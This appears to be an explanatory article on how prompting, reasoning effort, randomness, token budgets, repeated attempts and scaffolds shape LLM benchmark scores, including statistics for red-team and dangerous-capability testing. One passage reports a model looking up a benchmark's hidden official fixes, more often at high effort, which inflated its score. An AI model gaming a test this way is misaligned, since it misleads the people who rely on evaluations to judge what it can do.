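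Telling a model to "think step by step" matters much less if the model already reasons without being told. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction on GPQA Diamond in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asking each question 25 times. Compared with a prompt that forbade any explanation, it raised the average score of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which have reasoning built in, gained about 3% each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. Even the larger gains overstate what a typical user would see, because many of the older models wrote out some steps by default.

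The instruction can also make a model less consistent. The number of questions Gemini 1.5 Pro got right on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%, because it sometimes made mistakes on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

Telling the model that it is an expert, another popular tip, seems to help little. Researchers at the Wharton School tested it on six models with graduate-level questions and found no consistent gain, as Knowledge at Wharton reports in *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. Meincke, who worked on the study, told Penn Today that personas matter less than people assumed when language models first came out.

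### Reasoning on and off

A reasoning setting does what the prompt "think step by step" was meant to do, but more reliably, because developers train the model to write out its reasoning without being asked. The lowest setting differs between companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that one Gemini model still reasons a little at its lowest setting, so models tested with reasoning "off" are not all tested under the same conditions.

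Several studies changed only this setting. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) asked models to find the shortest path through a maze shown as an image. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set tasks that require close inspection of an image, such as counting, and *CaveBench* (2026) asked questions about physical apparatus. The table also includes the ordering problems.

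| Task | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | GPT-5.5 | 15% (none) | 96% (medium) |
| Ordering problems | GPT-5.4 | 77.1% (none) | 99.9% (high) |
| Word meanings | GPT-5 Nano | 77.0% (low) | 84.3% (highest) |
| Word meanings | GPT-5.5 | 95.0% (low) | 95.6% (extra high) |
| Close inspection of images | GPT-5.5 | 2.4% (none) | 10.6% (extra high) |
| Physical apparatus | A Gemini model | 15.5% (low) | 8.0% (high) |

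The effect of reasoning ranges from a gain of 81 points to a loss of 7.5, and the maze results help explain why. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved all eight of the simplest mazes, which have few or no walls, so it could read the images. It failed when it had to search for a route, which reasoning allowed it to do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 4% of the mazes with or without reasoning, because its generation of Claude models had trouble reading the image. Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation, rose from 6% to 80% when Rodríguez Salgado supplied the maze as a grid of text. A tester who had changed only the reasoning setting would have concluded that Sonnet could not solve mazes.

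More reasoning usually helps on long tasks too, but not always. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), where agents analyse company data, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in reasoning. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), where agents repair faulty neural networks, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% on low, 35% on medium and 50% on extra high. The dip is probably partly luck. Claude Opus 5.5's two runs on medium scored 18% and 28%, a bigger difference than between any two of its settings.

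Even when more reasoning raises a model's average score, some tasks can go from solved to failed. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning settings for eight models. When they moved GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra high on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight it had solved before. They ran each task only once per setting, and a follow-up with repeated runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that extra reasoning harms a model, but they are a good reason not to read much into one failure at the top setting.

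Sun and colleagues also found that extra reasoning effort can raise a score without improving problem-solving. In one programming benchmark, the official fix was hidden in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted web access, the model's score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

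### Random seeds and decoding settings

Scores vary even when the prompt and reasoning setting are fixed, because most systems choose each token partly at random. A *seed* determines the random choices. The *temperature* sets how often the system picks less likely tokens, and the *top-p* setting excludes the least likely ones.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each. On the 30-problem AIME 2024 exam and another small test, changing only the random seed produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature could shift scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p or the computer that ran the model could each shift them by up to 8.

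Much of the seed effect comes from the small number of questions. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, its score will have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points from luck alone, which is enough to reorder a ranking. Over ten runs, two of the models averaged 37.0% and 36.3% on AIME 2024, with standard deviations of 6.6 and 4.3 points. If their scores are roughly normally distributed, a single run of each would put the weaker model ahead nearly half the time. Several published improvements disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests, and they recommend at least ten runs on a benchmark this small.

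These were small models, and larger ones may be more consistent. But *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that most commercial providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, don't let testers remove the randomness by fixing the seed.

### Whether an ability that needs the right prompt counts

When a model succeeds only with a carefully worded prompt, the person who wrote the prompt sometimes deserves the credit. If the prompt explains how to test for happy numbers, for example, a correct answer shows only that the model can follow the method. But "think step by step" contains no information about happy numbers, and it worked across 500 different questions, so the March version of GPT-4 must have supplied the method itself. A fair check is whether someone who doesn't know the answers can write the prompt once and use it on new questions.

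Good prompts also tend to be clear, ordinary instructions. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 prompt variants and found that those with high scores also gave steadier results. The high-scoring prompts used precise technical terms and explicit instructions. A person given a vague request might also do the wrong task, and few people would conclude that the person was unable to do the right one.

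The sceptic is right, however, that a model can be unreliable at a task it is able to do. Suppose that users word a request in ten equally common ways, and that a model succeeds 95% of the time with one of them and 20% with each of the other nine. Users would then succeed only 27.5% of the time on average. Someone assessing whether criminals could misuse the model should use the 95% figure, because criminals can search for the prompt that works. If a company is about to give the model to its customers, it should use the 27.5% figure or find a way to supply the good prompt automatically.

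Whether a model passes also depends on the standard used. Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4o 100 times on each question and applied three standards for a pass: at least 51 correct answers, at least 90, or all 100. When all 100 had to be correct, GPT-4o barely beat random guessing with most versions of the prompt, but it did much better when 51 were enough.

### Choosing a prompt on the test itself

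Testers who try many prompts and pick the best can easily overstate how well it works. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. Each measured score has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the random errors are independent across prompts, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, but that prompt will average only 50% on new questions. In practice, scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together, so the inflation is usually smaller.

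Picking the best prompt separately for each question is much worse. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions would get 99.9% of them right at least once in ten independent tries.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another. The same applies to reasoning settings, although luck matters less when there are only three or four to choose from. The main ranking in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* uses each model's score at the setting where it did best on the test. The paper also compares the top three models at the same setting, and their order does not change.

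Choosing the prompt that scores best on the test questions inflates the score, so it can make a model look more capable than it is but is unlikely to make it look less capable. If a tester tries 20 sensible prompts on the test questions and the best still scores close to zero, the failure is more convincing than a zero from one prompt.

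## Token budgets and repeated attempts

A model with a good prompt and a high reasoning setting can still fail because the test ends before it finishes. Most tests of agents limit the tokens, steps, time or money a run may use. When an agent reaches the limit, the software stops it and usually records a failure. An agent that was one command away from repairing a program then gets the same zero as one that never found the fault.

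Agents can reach a token limit sooner than people expect, because many budgets count what the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent typically rereads its whole history before each step. A run of 100 steps with an average history of 50,000 tokens therefore uses five million tokens, although the agent wrote only a small part of them.

To see how much a limit matters, testers can give the model a large budget and record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. The score at any smaller budget *t* is then:

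score(*t*) = runs that succeeded within *t* tokens / all runs

This gives a curve of performance against computing used. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. If it has been flat for a long time, more tokens of the same kind probably won't help. The early part of the curve can be too low, as METR (2026) notes, because an agent that knows it has little to spend may work differently. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do.)

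### What larger budgets added

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured these curves. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The study tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, which cover computer security, it used results AISI had already collected on an overlapping set of models.

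McFadyen and colleagues relaxed three common limits. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run on the main benchmarks and up to 100 million on the security benchmarks. They used *context compaction*, in which the model replaces the older part of a long history with a summary and carries on. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per run on the main benchmarks. In half of those runs the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that the system had saved it. Each model had five runs per task under each condition.

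The table compares the usual published limit for each main benchmark with the limit in the study. The gains are averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
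| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so the average gain is between one and two problems per model. The gains on the top two benchmarks also varied widely between models.

TerminalBench looks almost unaffected partly because the comparison starts from its longest time limit, which corresponds to 7.3 million tokens. Its limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. A companion post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, instead compares one million tokens with ten million. Between those budgets, scores rose by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and by about 22% on mathematics and expert knowledge, though Humanity's Last Exam stopped at five million. These appear to be relative increases, since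 scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam each rose by less than 12 points.

On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. The models answered the medical questions without any tools, so they had little to check their answers against.

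Even the larger budgets were sometimes too small. In the runs with feedback, 39% of the failures on TerminalBench came from running out of tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most other failed runs were stopped after the model gave at least three equivalent answers in a row. Those failures are better evidence of a limit, although a different scaffold might have got the model unstuck.

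Readers of published scores can rarely tell whether a model ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 published sources describing tests on these benchmarks, 69% reported no token limit and 93% reported no cost limit.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on TerminalBench and the security tasks. The pattern was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks.

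Two models can therefore look similar on a small budget and very different on a large one. The newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and they needed fewer tokens on only some benchmarks. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than earlier ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Large token budgets began to help fairly recently. Before November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many models got stuck early and extra tokens mostly added to the cost. The models released around that time could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so testers who kept the lower limit could have missed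 those successes to save fairly little per run.

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI compared the working time of skilled people with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 security tasks. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human working time)^*b*, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long would need about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives a looser rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Its estimates rise much faster than the formula's, so it is safer to rely on the general trend than on any of these figures. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in software and security.

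Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. One security exercise would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who set the limit at 10 million could easily have concluded that the exercise was too complex for AI.

Token limits also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI estimates each model's *time horizon*, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's security tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

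### Reporting scores against cost

Since one model can have many scores, some researchers want benchmarks to publish the whole curve of scores against test-time compute. Noam Brown, an AI researcher, proposed this in a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. He argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that a single number hides trends in ability and safety, and that companies' safety frameworks should account for people who spend heavily on computing.

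In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Joel Becker of METR (writing as joelbkr) suggests letting a model spend until its score stops rising or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would cost for the same task. Many benchmarks stop far short of this. On WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems described earlier, a person would probably need a few hours per task, or hundreds of dollars of labour, while models spend a few dollars at most. In the original tests on PaperBench, where the task is to reproduce research papers, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long.

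Agents sometimes stop before they reach a test's limit. In PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a language model, but several stopped on their own after an average of two to four hours, even though longer runs tended to score higher. Raising the limit alone will not fix this, so a tester may need to tell the agent to keep working.

METR's note describes several ways to reduce a curve to a single number. Testers can report the score at a fixed cost, the cost of reaching a fixed score, or the *expenditure horizon*, which is the largest sum at which an agent still does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. METR first applied the expenditure horizon to a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and The Decoder, a technology news site, called the early results underwhelming. If a curve flattens early, as on HealthBench, METR thinks the ordinary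 score is good enough.

A rising curve doesn't mean that success is affordable. On AISI's security tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 50% to 70% takes four doublings, or 16 times the cost. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes a similar pattern for repeated attempts at several benchmarks, where each further point cost exponentially more over most of the range. (A later section covers how to choose a budget.)

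### Succeeding at least once

Testers can also spend a budget on many separate attempts. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success, known as *pass@k*, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A small *p* can produce a high pass@k. With *p* at 2%:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
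|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

Someone who tried this task once would almost certainly see a failure, while someone who tried it 100 times would probably see a success.

In practice testers don't know *p* and must estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Putting the measured success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. McFadyen and colleagues use an unbiased estimator that Mark Chen and colleagues published in 2021. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, and *n* is at least *k*, the estimate is:

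pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Suppose two of ten attempts succeed and the tester wants pass@5. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using 20% as *p* in the simpler formula would give 67%. If all ten attempts fail, the estimator gives zero, but the true pass@5 could still be well above zero.

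For any *p* above zero, pass@k approaches 100% as *k* grows. Even a program that typed random characters would eventually write a correct proof, so a success after a billion attempts would be very weak evidence of a model's ability. METR quotes *cost-of-pass*, a measure that accounts for the cost of repeated attempts by dividing the cost of one attempt by *p*. At $2 an attempt and a 2% success rate, a correct answer costs $100 on average, which might be cheap for a mathematical proof but far too expensive for a train timetable.

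### Recognising the correct attempt

If each of 100 attempts has a 2% chance of success, the user gets about two correct answers and 98 wrong ones. This is useful only if someone can tell which are correct. For some tasks, a program can check the answers by running tests on code or verifying each step of a formal proof. According to METR's note, AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, solved close to 0% of problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

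Without such a check, extra attempts help much less. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study that METR quotes, found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as attempts increased ten-thousandfold. Two common ways of choosing an answer without a reliable check are to take the most frequent one and to have another model score them. In the study, both methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts. When *p* is 2%, the correct answer will rarely be the most frequent one unless the wrong answers are all different.

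The check also has to be very accurate. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If *p* is 2%, about 67% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers instead, that share falls to 29%.

The scores in McFadyen and colleagues' study also depend on someone recognising the right answer. On most benchmarks they counted a run as a success if any answer in it was correct, even when the model had no way to know which one. Scored this way, allowing further answers added between 6.4 points (on FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (on Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. They had removed the multiple-choice questions because an agent could have tried every option. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks,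 with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

The HealthBench gains may also be too large because an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, marked the answers, and its marks often differed considerably from those of two stronger models. McFadyen and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the marks were too high about as often as too low. Their argument holds for an average, but picking the highest of several marks favours the ones that happen to be too high.

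With a fixed token budget, making more attempts leaves fewer tokens for each, and starting again helps little when an agent needs many steps to make progress. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten separate runs, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

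### When repetition changes nothing

The table for *p* = 2% describes a single task. It shouldn't be used for a benchmark on which a model scores 2%, because the model's chance of success may vary widely between tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks. If the model has a 2% chance on each, 100 attempts at every task would solve about 867. If it always succeeds on 20 tasks and never on the rest, 100 attempts would still solve only 20. A single run would score about 2% in both cases.

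Real models fall between these extremes. GPT-5 solved about 25% of FrontierMath problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. If its chance of solving each problem had been 25% per run, it would have solved practically all of them in 32 runs.

Models can be even more consistent on short questions. LiveNerf, an open-source project, monitors whether Claude Opus 5.5 has become worse since its release. To choose questions for the project, NinjaHawk (*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, 2026) tested the model four times on each of 2,336 questions from science, mathematics and general knowledge tests. The model answered about 93% correctly on the first try, and for about 97% of the questions, its four answers were either all right or all wrong. If it had had a 93% chance of answering each question correctly on each try, that would have been true of only about 75%.

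The figures imply that more than half of the first-try failures came on questions the model missed all four times. But four tries can't distinguish a question the model will never answer correctly from one it answers correctly 2% of the time, because it would still miss the second kind on all four tries 92% of the time. LiveNerf is good evidence that a few retries rarely help on questions like these, but weak evidence about the effect of a thousand.

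LiveNerf kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got right and asked them every day. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. The project found no sign of a decline, though it could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more. Flawed questions may also explain some of the model's inconsistency. NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions and found that eight had answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 were ambiguous.

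### What a run of failures rules out

The formula for repeated attempts also works in reverse. Suppose a model fails *n* times out of *n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05 gives:

upper bound on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
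| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The bound is the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the failures, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. When the number of attempts, *n*, is more than about 30, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the bound. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

A single failed attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. Even ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 25%. AISI's study used five runs per task, which can't rule out a 45% success rate on a task the model failed every time.

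*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) applies this reasoning to claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The tester first chooses a threshold, such as a success rate of 1%, and then tests whether the model's true rate is below it. If every attempt fails, a threshold of 10% takes 29 attempts, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. At AISI's average of $10 for a long run, the 1% threshold would cost about $3,000 per task. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations used too few attempts to support the policy claims attached to them.

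A test can also have too few attempts to show that a model's success rate is below a threshold, even when it is. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the tester plans 59 attempts, the fewest that could show this. A model with a true success rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of failing all 59. In the other 45% of cases, it succeeds at least once, and the tester can't conclude that its rate is below 5%.

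Testing many abilities at once also takes more attempts per ability. If a tester checks 20 abilities, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring an ability rare, the chance of at least one wrong declaration can reach 64%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by 20. To conclude that a model succeeds less than 10% of the time, the tester then needs 57 failures in a row for each ability instead of 29.

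#### Stopping early

Testers can save attempts by checking the evidence after each one and stopping as soon as it is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt a method that does this, the statistician Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts the same test to detect when an AI agent has become worse, and points out that saving attempts matters for agents because every attempt costs money.

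Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's success rate is 10% or only 1%, with about a 5% chance of error either way. Each failure is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely if the rate is 1%, so the tester multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by 1.1. Each success is ten times as likely if the rate is 10%, so the tester divides the odds by ten. The tester stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction, which takes 31 attempts if they all fail. If the true rate is 1%, the test takes about 40 attempts on average, while a test of fixed size with the same error rates takes 61. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the ability is absent.

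#### When no failures are enough

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. If none of 520 prompts succeeds, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A test of this size can still miss rare harms. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would pass only 0.5% of the time, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass 59% of the time.

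Kaur uses this result against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. For common failures, a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed harm. Testing for very rare failures takes an impractical number of prompts, so developers need other kinds of evidence. The same applies to claims that AI cannot do something. A few hundred attempts can show that success is uncommon under the test conditions, but no practical number can show that it never happens.

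The calculation also assumes independent attempts. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and the model tends to respond to them in the same way. With ten prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Similarly, an expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has made one attempt by Kaur's count, and a second would require starting over.

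### One task, one configuration

The upper bound on the success rate applies only to the configuration that produced the failures. If a tester gave a model 1,000 attempts at AISI's 20-hour security exercise, with a limit of one million tokens each, every attempt would almost certainly fail, and the upper bound would be 0.3%. More attempts at that limit would make the estimate more precise, but it still couldn't be used to predict how often the model would succeed with 30 million tokens or more.

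Kaur makes this point by treating the success rate as a property of the model and the test procedure together. To find out whether a procedure can reveal an ability, Kaur recommends a *positive control*, which means trying the procedure on a model known to have the ability. Suppose the procedure succeeds on 90% of the models that pose the risk in question and gives a false alarm on 10% of the others. A single negative result then divides the odds that a model poses the risk by nine. By Kaur's measure, that is as much evidence as a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts gives about whether a harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. Improving the procedure can therefore take much less effort than repeating it.

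The bound also covers only the tasks in the test, unless the tester chose them at random from a larger set. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that random sampling from a defined population can support a conclusion about the average over that population, whatever the model is like inside. But for a rule that should hold in every case, such as correct addition, a model could make all of its errors on problems that nobody tested. Wu and colleagues prove that in general no feasible number of questions can rule this out without further assumptions about the model.

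If a model fails on 100 legal questions drawn at random from a court's records, its success rate on all of that court's questions is probably below 3%. But if a lawyer picked the 100 questions because they looked hard for AI, the model could still answer all the others correctly.

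## Tools and the programs built around a model

The program around a model, called a scaffold, controls what the model sees before each step. If the scaffold leaves out what the model learned in earlier steps, repeating a test even a thousand times reveals little about the model. Chatbots that search the web or run code also have scaffolds, so many people test a scaffold without knowing it.

### One turn of a scaffold

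An agent might have to work out from a spreadsheet how much a company's sales grew in a year. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and instructions for requesting them. The model can only produce text, so it writes a request, such as a few lines of code that open the file and add up two columns. The scaffold runs the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes do no harm, and copies the output or error message into the conversation. It then sends the conversation back to the model, which writes its next request. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

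The conversation grows with every turn and may become too long for the model to take in. Some scaffolds then delete the oldest part, while others have the model summarise it or keep notes in a file. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list other possible parts of a scaffold, such as written guides to particular kinds of work, calls to other models, and a procedure for choosing among several answers.

Each of these additions can prevent a common kind of failure, but not every version of it:

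| Failure | What the scaffold adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | A place to run code | The model codes the wrong calculation |
| Missing fact | Web search or files | The model trusts a bad page, or never searches |
| Lost context | Notes or summaries | The summary leaves out the detail that matters |
| Unchecked answer | Tests, or a second look by a model | The checker makes the same mistake |

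Tools also create new ways to fail. In one task that METR set in early 2026, an agent could query an unknown function a limited number of times. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, used most of its queries in a script that didn't print the results, so those queries gave it no information.

### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a test from the organisation ARC Prize, made up of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to achieve it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them.

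The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a model gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored only 48%.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best frontier model scored 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 was reported at 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Someone who saw only the March score could reasonably have concluded that AI was very bad at learning unfamiliar games.

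ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked for the causes of failure in the models' own reasoning, which it compared with a winning strategy for each game. OpenAI followed this up with GPT-5.6 Sol and traced much of the trouble to the scaffold, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began to delete the oldest moves.

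OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning between moves and summarised a long history instead of losing the start of it. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra itself, with and without these changes, and found a larger difference.

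#### The model's share and the setup's share

ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that each developer built for its model.

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
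| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra figures are from ARC Prize's November announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2's 79% is from Mowshowitz's earlier post on that model. The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup, but a score so far above 79% almost certainly belongs in the right-hand column.

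With the model held fixed, the better setup adds between 19 and 37 points. The choice of model matters even more. On the standard setup and the unpublished games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, a gain of 55 points. The Next Web's headline about the 99.9%, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only half right. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) The same kind of memory took the older model only to 38.3%, on games that seem to be somewhat easier. Many models were still failing in the autumn of 2026, when ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.4%.

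The setup can also change which model scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 is about nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but about two points behind with the memory features. The gap between Astra's 100% with the memory features and Fable's 79% on the standard setup therefore reflects different setups as well as different models.

The amount of reasoning mattered far less with the adapter than in the standard setup. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned. With the adapter, it ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the lowest score came with reasoning turned off. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from better handling of the conversation history. A tester who had only the standard setup would have concluded that extra reasoning has a large effect,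 but most of that effect disappears when the model retains the game's history.

ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the standard setup. The Decoder reports that, in reply to OpenAI's July post, ARC Prize said leaving out developer-specific settings makes comparisons fair. It also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to win using only its own notes. OpenAI answers that its products always run with these settings, so a test without them measures something nobody uses. ARC Prize's case is strong for ranking models, but whether AI can learn these games depends on the best workable setup, and with that setup it has been able to since September. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

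### Checking and revising proofs

Scaffolds can also help on tasks that need no outside tools. MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. Human graders gave the chosen proofs about 13 of 42 points, well short of a medal.

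Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then built a procedure in which the same model checked its own work. Gemini wrote a proof and improved it. With a different prompt, it then checked the proof line by line and listed errors and gaps. It used the list to correct the proof, and the checks and corrections continued until a proof had passed several times in a row. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang reported correct solutions to five of the six problems, which would be worth 35 points and a gold medal.

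MathArena had already allowed 32 tries per problem, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. Choosing among 32 proofs doesn't help if all of them have a gap, whereas a list of errors gives the model something to fix. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since different people graded the proofs and the amounts of computing differed. In the first version of the paper, Huang and Yang also gave the model a general hint on two problems, to try induction on one and coordinates on the other. Without those two, the remaining three would still be worth 21 points, more than MathArena's result.

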